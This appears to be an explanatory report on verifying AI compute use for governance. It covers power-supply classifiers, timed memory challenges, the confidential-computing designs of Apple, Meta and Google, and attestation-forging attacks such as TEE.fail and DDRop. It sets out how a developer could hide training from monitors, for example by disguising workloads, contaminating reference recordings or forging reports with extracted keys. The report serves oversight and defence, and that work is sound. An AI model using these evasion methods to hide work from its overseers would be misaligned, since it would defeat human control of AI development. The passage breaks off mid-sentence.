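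Current GPUs lack such a counter. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that even the H100 has no sealed logging, and that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters it does have. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says a trustworthy counter would need tamper-resistant memory that keeps its contents without power and that only one protected component can read or write. As one option, it suggests putting ordinary flash memory in a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, because sudden voltage changes can make a chip malfunction. The paper treats this as a research task.

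Baker and colleagues describe a variant that avoids permanent storage. The inspectorate gives the chip a password at startup, which the chip keeps in ordinary memory, and later asks for it back. A chip that has restarted in the meantime no longer has the password, but every power cut also erases it. Both versions detect departures from the approved firmware, so neither helps if the approved firmware runs an undeclared job.

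Performance counters, which record how busy each part of the chip is, would help with that case. Confidential mode turns them off to protect a tenant, but this has little purpose when the secrets belong to the hardware's owner. An inspectorate might therefore prefer NVIDIA's developer setting, which leaves them on, but it would then rely on readings that the developer's own server collects. Reading detailed counters is also slow. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a system called WAVE that used 24 counters to identify which model a GPU was running, with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy and an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 per cent.

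The chip could refuse to change mode unless a second party agreed, instead of only detecting the change. Baker and colleagues discuss this for secure boot, which hardware owners can often turn off. They expect that a firmware update could remove that option, although vendors' past attempts left flaws that others exploited. It might also be possible to transfer the maker's authority over firmware to the inspectorate by revoking the maker's key. Locking confidential mode in the same way would need NVIDIA's cooperation. The lock would stop the developer from leaving the mode but not from starting a second confidential virtual machine within it, so the locked firmware would also have to record every job.

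Whoever controls the lock could refuse to release it when a developer urgently needs to repair a server. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise for a related scheme in which chips work only with a current licence. A few of the developer's own chips would issue the licences, and the inspectorate would monitor all communication with them. The inspectorate would learn which chips were in use without being able to stop any of them. The developer would keep spare licensing chips in a secure place in case someone sabotaged the first ones.

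Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the bandwidth of the cables between groups of GPUs. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires little. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else, so they can serve customers but cannot usefully join a larger training run. The limit requires inspectors on site but no access to the developer's code. It would not be enough for the threshold in Gloria Z's example, because 128 GPUs at full speed reach 10^24 operations on their own in about 90 days.

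### Reading the power supply

The inspectorate can measure a chip's electricity use without going through the developer's software. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected it would be hard to recognise a chip's work from its power use against a determined state, but thought it might be feasible if the inspectorate had temporary access to the developer's code and could collect correctly labelled examples. Several trials in 2026 give a better idea of what is possible.

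The easiest readings to obtain come from the GPU itself. Rahman and Tajdari collected them from 93 training jobs, 59 of which they had disguised as other work, as well as 40 inference jobs and 19 non-AI jobs. Their classifier was 98 per cent accurate across nine types of GPU but detected only 43 per cent of one kind of disguised training that it had not been trained on. These readings also pass through the developer's server, so they are open to the forgery that Monfared and colleagues describe.

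A probe outside the chip avoids this. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used a coil that fits around a cable and measures changes in current. The study recorded 930 five-second traces on one NVIDIA H200, covering 17 language models and 25 other programs. Its classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. Gargiulo then made 680 more recordings of training under four disguises and tested a detector on each disguise after training it only on the others. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four cases. On a disguised form of low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent. A second test, which looked for each update of the weights, raised detection to at least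 98 per cent.

These classifiers learn from examples of cheating, so they are weakest against methods missing from those examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 and hid bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared work. The detector caught all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The figures for the weak cases above come from the same paper.

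One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a very good result for one GPU, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A single event is too little to establish a rate, and this one happened while the GPU was idle, so a busy site might have fewer. The inspectorate would still need a way to dismiss most alarms without a visit. The trial also used a model of only 168 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and its operator could not touch the probe and did not adapt to the detector.

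The recordings of permitted work are another weak point, because the inspectorate has to make them on the developer's chips. Some mistakes are obvious, as when Kimpson left out recordings of an idle GPU and the alarm sounded almost the whole time the GPU was idle. Others can go unnoticed. When Kimpson used the idle recordings to set the alarm's threshold but not to teach the detector what normal work was, the detector missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm on declared work. The inspectorate could discover this by openly running some training as a test. The working monitor flagged all of that training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17 per cent of it.

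Even that test may fail if the developer secretly runs training while the inspectorate records. In Kimpson's trial, adding 18 contaminated five-second windows to 340 clean ones reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, while the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of open training. The inspectorate must therefore control what the GPU runs during the recording. Baker and colleagues propose making the recordings on the inspectorate's own hardware instead, which prevents the developer from contaminating them but assumes that two chips of the same type behave alike.

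A meter for the whole site would be cheaper than 10,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detection method based on power use, which rises and falls with each iteration because GPUs training one model work in step. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and a meter that takes two readings a second. Of eight evasion strategies, only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration succeeded. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs.

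In small-scale tests, a developer that varied its iterations this way also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. If the same held for large models, a hidden run that would have taken 116 days would take between 224 and 426. However, a run on 100 GPUs would add only a small fluctuation to the power use of 10,000, so the inspectorate would probably want a meter on each server rather than one for the whole site.

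Meters are more useful for recognising training than for counting operations. The energy used per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the clock speed, the cooling and other factors, and Baker and colleagues expect that a power reading might only narrow a chip's activity down to several possible jobs. They mention that Meta's throughput while training Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which is as large as the hidden share in Gloria Z's example. The inspectorate would also have to check the building for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

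### Timed memory challenges

A GPU can read its own memory much faster than it can fetch data from anywhere else. In a timed memory challenge, the inspectorate has the GPU run a calculation over data it is supposed to hold, and a late answer suggests that the data were elsewhere. If the developer declares that a GPU is serving a particular model, the inspectorate can request a calculation over that model's weights. A GPU that had swapped them out to train something else would have to reload them before answering. The challenge addresses a gap in the attestation report, which does not cover the model.

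Monfared and colleagues designed a set of such tests for the worst case, in which the inspectorate trusts neither the server nor the GPU. Alongside the memory test, they use puzzles that many processor cores must work on together, calculations that must run one step after another, and large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in AI. The inspectorate sends a fresh random input, starts a timer, and checks both the answer and the time. It repeats this many times and compares the average time with the longest time a GPU doing its full share would need. A GPU that was busy with other work would take longer.

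The tests need no secret key in the chip, so a stolen attestation key would not defeat them. But they occupy the GPU while they run, so if the inspectorate tested each GPU for one per cent of the time, the developer would lose one per cent of its capacity. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles in particular also use considerable power and generate heat. The inspectorate would need a clock close to the GPUs, because delays on a long network connection could hide a slow answer or make a prompt one look late. Monfared and colleagues offer the measurements as rough indicators of use rather than proof, and the developer could still hide work between challenges if it can predict them.

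### At home and abroad

All these remedies eventually produce an unexplained result, such as a missing report, a jump in a counter or an odd power reading. The usefulness of that result depends on what the inspectorate can do next.

A domestic regulator may have the legal power to enter the building and impose fines. It can attach its own probes, supervise the reference recordings and send someone the same day to inspect a GPU that is not reporting. The law can also make failure to report an offence in itself. The fine then partly serves the purpose that withholding a key serves for a cloud tenant, because it gives the developer a reason to send reports whatever it is running. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation already treats a refusal to cooperate as a likely sign of a violation.

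The threat of a fine is most effective against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. A company with shareholders and a licence to lose may often fit that description. The better the regulator's evidence, the smaller the fine needed to deter such a company. If a hidden run would be worth 100 million dollars to it if undetected, and the chance of being caught is 90 per cent, a fine above about 11 million makes cheating unprofitable on average. If the regulator's alarms are so unreliable that it could prove only one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 900 million.

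A foreign inspectorate has neither power unless the developer's government grants it by treaty, and that government may be helping the developer cheat. Remedies against a state, such as sanctions, export controls or abandoning the agreement, also hurt the country that uses them, so it will hesitate to act on an ambiguous reading. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to such findings gradually, first with a request for clarification, then with focused investigation and more intrusive checks, and finally with a temporary pause of the data centre or partial penalties. The inspectorate could not take those steps for thousands of alarms a day.

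Scher and Thiergart designed their mechanisms with a well-resourced state as the opponent. They leave a closer study of domestic regulation, where opponents are weaker, to later work. They think greater physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. A domestic regulator could obtain that access by law, whereas two rival states would have to negotiate it before either could rely on the other's reports.

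## Apple, Meta and Google prove to users what their own servers run

Users of several commercial AI services already rely on a company that both owns the servers and writes the software they run, just as a developer under inspection does. For example, when summarising a long conversation takes a larger model than a phone can run, the phone sends the text to servers run by Apple, Meta or Google. The user would like proof that the company cannot read or keep the text.

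End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, cannot provide this proof because the model has to read the text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a design document for the service Apple introduced in 2024, explains why a promise isn't enough either. Researchers generally cannot check a company's claim that it does not log users' data, and a later version of the software might start logging by accident. An attestation report alone helps little, because users, like an inspectorate, cannot tell from a hash which program it identifies.

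### Apple's additions to attestation

Private Cloud Compute runs on servers that Apple builds around its own chips. Each server has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor also found in iPhones, which holds the server's keys. The user's phone obtains the public keys of a few servers, checks their certificates and attestation reports, and encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

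Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add code while the server is running. Apple left out the tools administrators usually use to log in, and the general-purpose logging that might copy a user's text into a file. The server encrypts its storage with new keys after every restart, so anything written there earlier becomes unreadable.

These measures restrain administrators and intruders but not Apple itself, which signs the code and could sign a version that keeps users' messages. Apple therefore records the measurement of all code that runs on the service in a public append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. The user's device encrypts requests only for servers whose measurements match an entry, so Apple has to log a program before using it on anyone's data. Apple also cannot show researchers one program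 while running another on users' messages.

The log keeps Apple from hiding harmful software for long, but it does not stop Apple from running it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a bad version could be in use for three months before an outsider could examine it. Someone then has to find the harmful part. Apple publishes every release as machine code, but it publishes source code for only some of the parts that matter most for security. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let a researcher check the log's consistency, download each release, run it on a Mac and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple also pays rewards for reported flaws. These measures work well against a covert adversary, because Apple knows that outsiders may examine any release.

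An owner could also run unmodified software on almost every server, tamper with one and send a particular person's requests to it. Apple calls its defence against this target diffusion. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and a single-use credential proves that the user is authorised without identifying them. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, chooses a small group of servers without knowing who is asking, and the phone encrypts the request only for that group. Anyone who controls one server therefore sees only a small, arbitrary share of requests. Reading a particular person's requests would take a much wider attack, which others are more likely to notice. Apple says outsiders can test statistically whether the load balancer chooses servers fairly.

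Users cannot see the servers, and a tampered chip could sign a valid-looking attestation report. NVIDIA's security guarantees exclude sophisticated physical attacks, whereas Apple also plans for attackers with physical access and great expertise. During manufacture, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. It checks the server again on arrival at the data centre, where several Apple teams compare data from independent sources and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. The server receives the certificate that phones require only after these checks.

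These checks protect users against a supplier or technician who alters the hardware. Their protection against Apple itself is only as reliable as the outside observer. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) records that Ernst & Young also examined management's claims about the controls over this provisioning process from May 2025 to April 2026. This kind of examination assesses whether the company's controls work, not what is inside the servers.

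### What the auditors of WhatsApp found

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise unread messages or suggest wording. Its design broadly resembles Apple's, including the relay and the anonymous credentials, but Meta does not make the chips that sign the reports. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), the service uses AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cloudflare keeps the log and signs each entry. WhatsApp lets users record the data their phone sent to the service and the attestation evidence it received, so they can have someone else check the evidence later.

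Meta's log is weaker than Apple's in two respects. Meta describes it as a simple log kept by a third party, without the linked hashes that let outsiders detect a removed entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to remove any. Meta also gives the code only to eligible researchers and keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private, although their hashes go into the log.

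The security firm Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks auditing the system before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The firm explains the most instructive ones in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

In two of them, the approved software started as the report described, but something outside the measurement could change what it did. The protected machine read configuration settings after the chip took the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to make the approved program load extra code that logged every message. Meta's software now allows only certain characters in the settings and rejects settings known to be dangerous.

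The other gap was that the measurement did not cover the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplies to describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have described a false device to gain access to protected memory. Meta now uses a modified bootloader that checks the tables, and tampering with them changes the measurement.

The phone also accepted the AMD firmware version given in the report, but outdated firmware that an attacker had compromised could report a current version. The phone now checks the reported version against AMD's certificate, which also covers the version and which the firmware cannot forge. Until Meta added a nonce to the report, someone who broke into one protected machine once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely on a fake server.

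The system also did not check whether a report came from one of Meta's own machines, so an attacker could have used a compromised AMD chip anywhere in the world to pose as part of the service. Meta now records the identities of its authorised processors in the external log. The servers that ran the models did not check the GPUs' attestation reports either. They now do so at start-up and shut down if a GPU fails the check. Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones, giving its reasons. One high-severity finding was that the software image lacked a reproducible build. Trail of Bits writes that full reproducibility is still difficult to achieve.

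Trail of Bits regards these as implementation mistakes rather than flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to make the same ones. That is reassuring for users, because a patch protects their next message. But a patch would not help an inspectorate that had already collected such reports for a year. Once the unmeasured settings were discovered, those reports would still prove which image had started, but not what it had done. The inspectorate could recover that evidence only if someone had kept a trustworthy record of the settings at the time.

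The audit also depended on the cooperation of Meta, which opened its system to the auditors because it wanted them to find the flaws, and then fixed them. A developer trying to evade inspection could leave a gap of this kind on purpose and call it an oversight. The inspectorate would therefore have to review everything the machine reads after the measurement, as well as the program whose hash it knows. It would also need to test how the program handles bad inputs from the owner. Trail of Bits says such tests would have caught many of the issues it found.

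### Connections that end at a different machine

The phone checks a report about one machine and sends its data over an encrypted connection, so it also relies on that machine being at the other end. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has led several studies of this assumption.

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, a server normally presents a certificate that ties its key to its name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses protocols in which an attestation report replaces this certificate. The client learns which software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to another machine that runs the same software, possibly in a different data centre, so the client can no longer assume, as cloud tenants do, that the machine is in a guarded building.

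A different fault allows relaying, in which a machine under the attacker's control forwards the client's nonce to a genuine protected machine and passes the genuine report back. The signature, hash and nonce are all correct, but the report describes a different machine from the one the client is connected to. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection during the handshake. It used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven was sufficient.

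Meta added its nonce to prevent the reuse of reports, and it also puts the server's public key in the report. To attack a design with both, an attacker must also obtain the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the protected machine. Sardar and colleagues assume that such a key can leak, and add that it may be predictable if the virtual machine's source of randomness is faulty. Needing the key makes the attack harder than simple forwarding, but with one leaked key an attacker could pass off a different machine as the one described in a genuine report.

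The researchers first reported the fault to a vendor in October 2025. The fault received a public vulnerability number in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Three vendors (Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys) have published advisories. Meta has not, and Sardar and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that its system remained vulnerable. In a talk also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar notes that Trail of Bits did not find the relay attacks in its long review.

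*Formal Proof of Insecurity of Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposal for Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) proposes fixing this by requesting the report after the handshake finishes, which it calls post-handshake attestation. By then the two ends share a secret, and the report can include a value derived from it. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the genuine machine, each with its own secret, so a report made for one does not match the other. Trail of Bits had recommended a similar design to developers building such connections, and Privasys switched to post-handshake attestation in September 2026. Sardar's group was still analysing its proposal formally, so it is not yet proven. To prevent diversion, the client also needs proof of whose server it has reached, such as an ordinary certificate.

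An inspectorate has more reason to worry about relaying than a user does, because the party it suspects runs the network. A developer with thousands of genuine chips could answer each request with a report from whichever machine was running approved software. The developer also wrote the software inside the protected machine and could make it leak the private key, so the inspectorate would need to confirm that the approved software keeps the key secret. The list of chip identities that the inspectorate needs for random requests would also show when a report came from the wrong processor.

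### When one company makes, owns and runs the chips

AMD and NVIDIA, both outside companies, vouch for Meta's hardware. Meta treats collusion with them as something its design cannot resist. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that the Trail of Bits audit and a separate one by the security firm NCC Group both concluded that users ultimately depend on assumptions of trust. Apple's original service has no outside chip maker, because Apple designs the chip itself. Apple also certifies the chip's key, signs the software, runs the data centre and writes the program on the phone that checks the report.

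Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected at the launch that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so attestation gives users only limited guarantees. Like any maker that certifies keys, Apple could forge a report with the hash of a published release while running different software. Researchers studying the published releases would find nothing wrong, because the software actually running would not be among them. Apple's own staff and the outside observer would be best placed to notice, because they watch servers receive their certificates.

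Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, leaves even more of the checking to the company. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes front-end servers, running in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, that receive the user's request and pass it to servers with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google says the TPU servers offer protection comparable to that of a typical TEE. An internal Google service compares attestation reports with Google's own reference values and gives a secret key to the servers that pass. The phone then accepts servers that can show they control the key. The user therefore learns that Google has checked the machines that run the model, but gets no report on them to check independently.

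Google publishes the hashes of the service's programs in a ledger before the programs handle any traffic, and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Until then, the main outside check is a review by NCC Group, on which ten consultants spent 100 person-days in 2025 (NCC Group, 2025). The review covered the system's architecture and selected components, including the relay and the ledger. It is evidence of how well Google designed those parts at that time, but it cannot show which software a given server is running today.

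Apple has since reduced how much users must rely on its word alone. In June 2026, it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of its AI workloads would run in Google's data centres on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, alongside Google's Titan security chip. At least two independent vendors must vouch for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

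| | Apple, own data centres | Apple on Google Cloud | WhatsApp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the chips that vouch | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | AMD and NVIDIA | AMD for front-end servers, Google for AI servers |
| Owns and runs the servers | Apple | Google | Meta | Google |
| Writes the software on the servers | Apple controls all of it | Apple controls all of it | Meta | Google |
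| Public record of the software | Log and software images | Software images | Hashes signed by Cloudflare, code for eligible researchers | Ledger of hashes |

With two independent vendors, at least two companies must cooperate to produce a false report, or one must break another's chip. This would considerably help an inspectorate too, although a government might be able to compel several vendors within its reach at once. When a single company fills every role, an inspectorate cannot treat the chip's signature as third-party evidence. It would have to send its own people to observe the factory and the issuing of certificates to servers, or find evidence that does not pass through the company's chips.

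### From one connection to everything the company ran

Gloria Z sees these services as a possible foundation for AI verification. Companies build them because customers want privacy, and an auditor would check much the same evidence that a user's app checks when it connects. Regulators could then add a checklist to existing infrastructure instead of persuading companies to build something costly and unprofitable. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is that the hardware is difficult to audit.

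A phone and an inspector may rely on similar checks, but they need to establish different things. A phone needs to establish that its data go only to a certain program, and it can enforce this itself by withholding the data, just as a cloud tenant withholds the key to its weights. An inspector needs to establish everything the company ran, much of which never involves a user. A server that trains a forbidden model overnight needs no data from phones, so they cannot stop it by withholding data. Its software need not appear in the log either, because the log lists only the programs that may handle users' data. Even a server that belongs to the service could do other work when it is not serving users, which leaves the same unexplained GPU time as before.

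Some of Apple's and Meta's additions would still be useful. A log entry for a private model is a published hash that commits the company to that model without revealing it. Months later, an inspectorate could ask to test the model in a secure room and check that it matches the hash. A developer that had deployed a model without its required safety tests could not substitute a safer one for the inspection. An independent log-keeper is especially valuable here because the developer must not be able to backdate or remove entries.

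Routing that hides the user's identity could help an inspector who poses as an ordinary customer. If the company cannot tell which requests come from the inspectorate, it cannot keep a well-behaved model for inspections and give the public a different one. The inspector's device could also save the attestation evidence for each answer, as WhatsApp's reports do. This would be a cheap way to check what a company offers the public, but it would not cover models that only the company's staff use, or the training of new ones.

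Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet to guard against tampering in the supply chain. An inspectorate would want a similar ledger of every AI chip the developer owns. Apple decides which machines belong to its service and has no reason to leave one out, because phones would refuse to use any machine missing from the ledger. A developer with something to hide would have a strong reason to leave machines out, so the inspectorate would have to compile the ledger from other sources, such as chip makers' sales records and its own on-site counts.

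## TEE.fail and later attacks: evidence signed with extracted keys

So far, the developer's easiest way to cheat has been to leave work out of its attestation reports while sending only true ones. From October 2025 onwards, university researchers showed that whoever controls a server can also produce false reports cheaply. TEE.fail, the first of these attacks, extracted a signing key from the processor. Later attacks caused a genuine chip to sign a false statement without extracting its keys.

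### Memory encryption that repeats itself

Current Intel and AMD server processors encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same place in memory always produce the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the connection between processor and memory cannot read the data directly but can see when a value recurs, and can sometimes infer the value from these repetitions. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a design choice made to protect more memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided the weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version had to cover up to a terabyte.

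Chuang and colleagues, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, were the first to read this traffic on DDR5, the memory type in current servers. The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000. The team spent less than $1,000 and say that hobbyists could do the same.

The TEE.fail attack extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its own attestation keys. The machine was fully updated and had Intel's best security status, so even a strict tenant would have accepted it. With that key, the researchers could certify their own attestation key outside any chip and sign a report about any software without running a TEE. Of the six guarantees, the genuine signer failed first. Correct measurement and current report failed with it, because the holder of the key can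 put any hash and any nonce into the report. The certificate still names the chip whose key was extracted, which matters later for limiting the damage.

On AMD, Chuang and colleagues recovered a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, which breaks secrecy, but they claim forged reports only for Intel. Zen 5, AMD's latest server generation, can hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone with equipment attached to the memory.

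Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's check without breaking its GPUs. Only the processor's report ties a GPU to the virtual machine it serves, because it attests to the software that checks the GPU. Once they could forge that report, they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own and ran GPU work with no protection. Several of the services they tested belong to blockchain networks, whose members own the machines.

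Extracted keys defeat the best of the cheap remedies for undeclared work, which was to ask random GPUs for their reports at random moments, along with the report of the virtual machine each was serving. A developer with an extracted key can forge the virtual machine's report and pair it with a real GPU report, since the GPU's report does not cover the job.

This also shows that attestation from two independent vendors adds security only where both vouch for the same component. Here Intel and NVIDIA signed evidence about different chips, so breaking Intel's signature was enough to defeat the combined attestation.

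### Old data that still decrypt

Encryption can hide data without showing that they are up to date, a property called freshness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of encryption to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone prevents you from writing a new line, the old line is still there and still makes sense when you unlock the book. Intel and AMD both gave up freshness so that they could protect large memories.

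DDRop, which researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, exploits this with a small circuit board that drops chosen writes to memory. The processor then continues with old data. The parts cost $159, not counting labour or development. Installing the board takes one visit of a few minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. Earlier devices for DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which a watchful administrator could notice, but this one runs at full speed.

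The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to alter what an up-to-date TDX system holds in memory, where earlier attacks only read it. The researchers started a virtual machine containing software of their choice and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's chip then signed a valid report containing the wrong measurement, without any key leaving the chip. An inspectorate would see a genuine signer, a current answer and the right machine, with nothing to suggest that the measurement was false.

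In TDX's default protection mode, the researchers could also read other customers' virtual machines. A stronger optional mode, which adds a cryptographic check on memory contents, prevents them from tampering with other customers' virtual machines but not from forging the measurement of their own. This gives a cloud tenant some protection but helps an inspectorate little, because its concern is with the owner's own virtual machines. The effect on AMD processors is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

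According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, rogue technicians, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and governments that compel a provider to open its racks might get the necessary physical access. A developer under inspection already has that access because it controls the building where the hardware is kept.

### Forged reports without opening the server

Fabricked and Mior attack AMD processors from software, so locked cages and cameras would not stop them. While an AMD server starts, a security co-processor inside the chip sets up a table recording who owns each part of memory and what they may do with it. Both attacks misdirect the co-processor's traffic inside the machine, so start-up appears to succeed but protections are missing.

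Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich report in *FABRICKED* (2026) that they could read and change anything in a victim's virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the disclosure to April.

Mior, also from ETH Zurich, achieves much the same through a separate flaw. It can forge valid reports, according to the project page, XCA's *Mior* (2026). XCA stands for "interconnect corruption attack", the researchers' name for this family of attacks. The researchers gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and its reports then described the harmless one (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, November 2026). In a separate test, they opened a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The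 team had only one Zen 5 chip to test. It thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable but had no means of checking.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, as well as a plug-in device such as a graphics card. Few outsiders could meet these requirements, which gives a tenant some reassurance, but an AI developer meets them on every server it owns.

| Attack | Made public | Shown on | What the attacker needed | What fell |
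|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Physical access, control of the software, under $1,000 | On Intel, the signature itself; on AMD, secrecy |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD servers | Control of the software | Secrecy and the truth of the report |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | One brief visit, control of the software, under $200 | On Intel, the measurement and, in the default mode, secrecy; less on AMD |
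| Mior | November 2026 | One AMD Zen 5 processor | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, a plug-in device | Secrecy and the measurement |

Choosing one chip maker over the other does not solve the problem. XCA reports that Staleus, another attack in the family, does not apply to Intel's TDX, which has no such co-processor as its root of trust. But the most serious damage from TEE.fail and DDRop was to Intel's attestation.

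The loss of secrecy also matters to an inspectorate that wants to test a model on the developer's premises without showing the developer the questions. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google used Skyfall, which they published together with Mior, to recover a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server. Skyfall does not forge attestation evidence, but if the inspectorate kept its test questions inside such a machine, the developer might be able to read them.

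### What the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds its newest Xeon 6 line to the list of affected processors and says that Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope. Both companies have since given the same answer to DDRop.

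NVIDIA's response is less clear. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* states that the researchers informed Intel in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, that all three acknowledged the finding, and that NVIDIA was reportedly preparing a statement. NVIDIA's white paper on confidential mode had already excluded "sophisticated" physical attacks. It is debatable whether that word fits an attack a hobbyist can carry out for under $1,000, though the attack targeted the processor's memory, not anything NVIDIA makes.

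Intel wrote in 2021 that its memory encryption offers some confidentiality against a physical attacker but no protection against altered or replayed data. It pointed to that publication when responding to WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory. Intel therefore saw no vulnerability to register. It also advised relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust.

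For a cloud tenant, this division of labour is defensible. Intel's design protects large virtual machines, and a provider with a reputation to lose guards the building. But as Goodin (2025) points out in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, all three companies assure customers that data stay safe even when an attacker has completely taken over the operating system, and a customer can easily take that assurance to cover more than it does.

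An inspectorate that follows Intel's advice will find that the party it suspects controls the platform's physical protection. The makers never promised the inspectorate otherwise. The fall in the price of the equipment from $170,000 to under $1,000 is alarming for a tenant because many more people can now afford the attack, including a single dishonest technician. It matters less to an inspectorate, because an AI developer that spends many millions on one training run could always have afforded $170,000. For the inspectorate, the research mainly made the attack harder to ignore.

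A fix for TEE.fail is also unlikely to come soon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips. Data centres will keep using these chips for years.

AMD treated Fabricked and Mior differently because its threat model for SEV-SNP explicitly distrusts the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. Fabricked has a fix. For Mior, AMD lists firmware dated August 2026 and planned to send server makers a further update in December. Customers then have to get the update from their server's maker. A cloud provider has good reason to install it quickly, but a developer that wanted to forge reports would not, so an inspectorate would have to set its own deadline and refuse reports from machines that missed it.

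### What an extracted key does to a record of training

To create an honest record of a training run, the developer could first give the inspectorate a commitment to its training data, meaning a hash that fixes the data without revealing them, and another to the model's starting weights. The training program would run inside confidential virtual machines and save a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, every hour. The machine would then sign a report containing the inspectorate's latest nonce and the hashes of the program, the data used during that hour, and the previous and new checkpoints.

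A thirty-day run produces 720 such links. Each one ties a new set of weights to the previous set, the data, and the program that turned the old weights into the new ones. The inspectorate can follow the whole chain without seeing any weights, and if it later wants to test the finished model, it can check that the model matches the last hash.

The value of the chain lies in the claim that this program, on this machine, really did produce the new checkpoint from the old one. Only the chip makes that claim. If the developer has extracted the key, each part of the record is worth something different:

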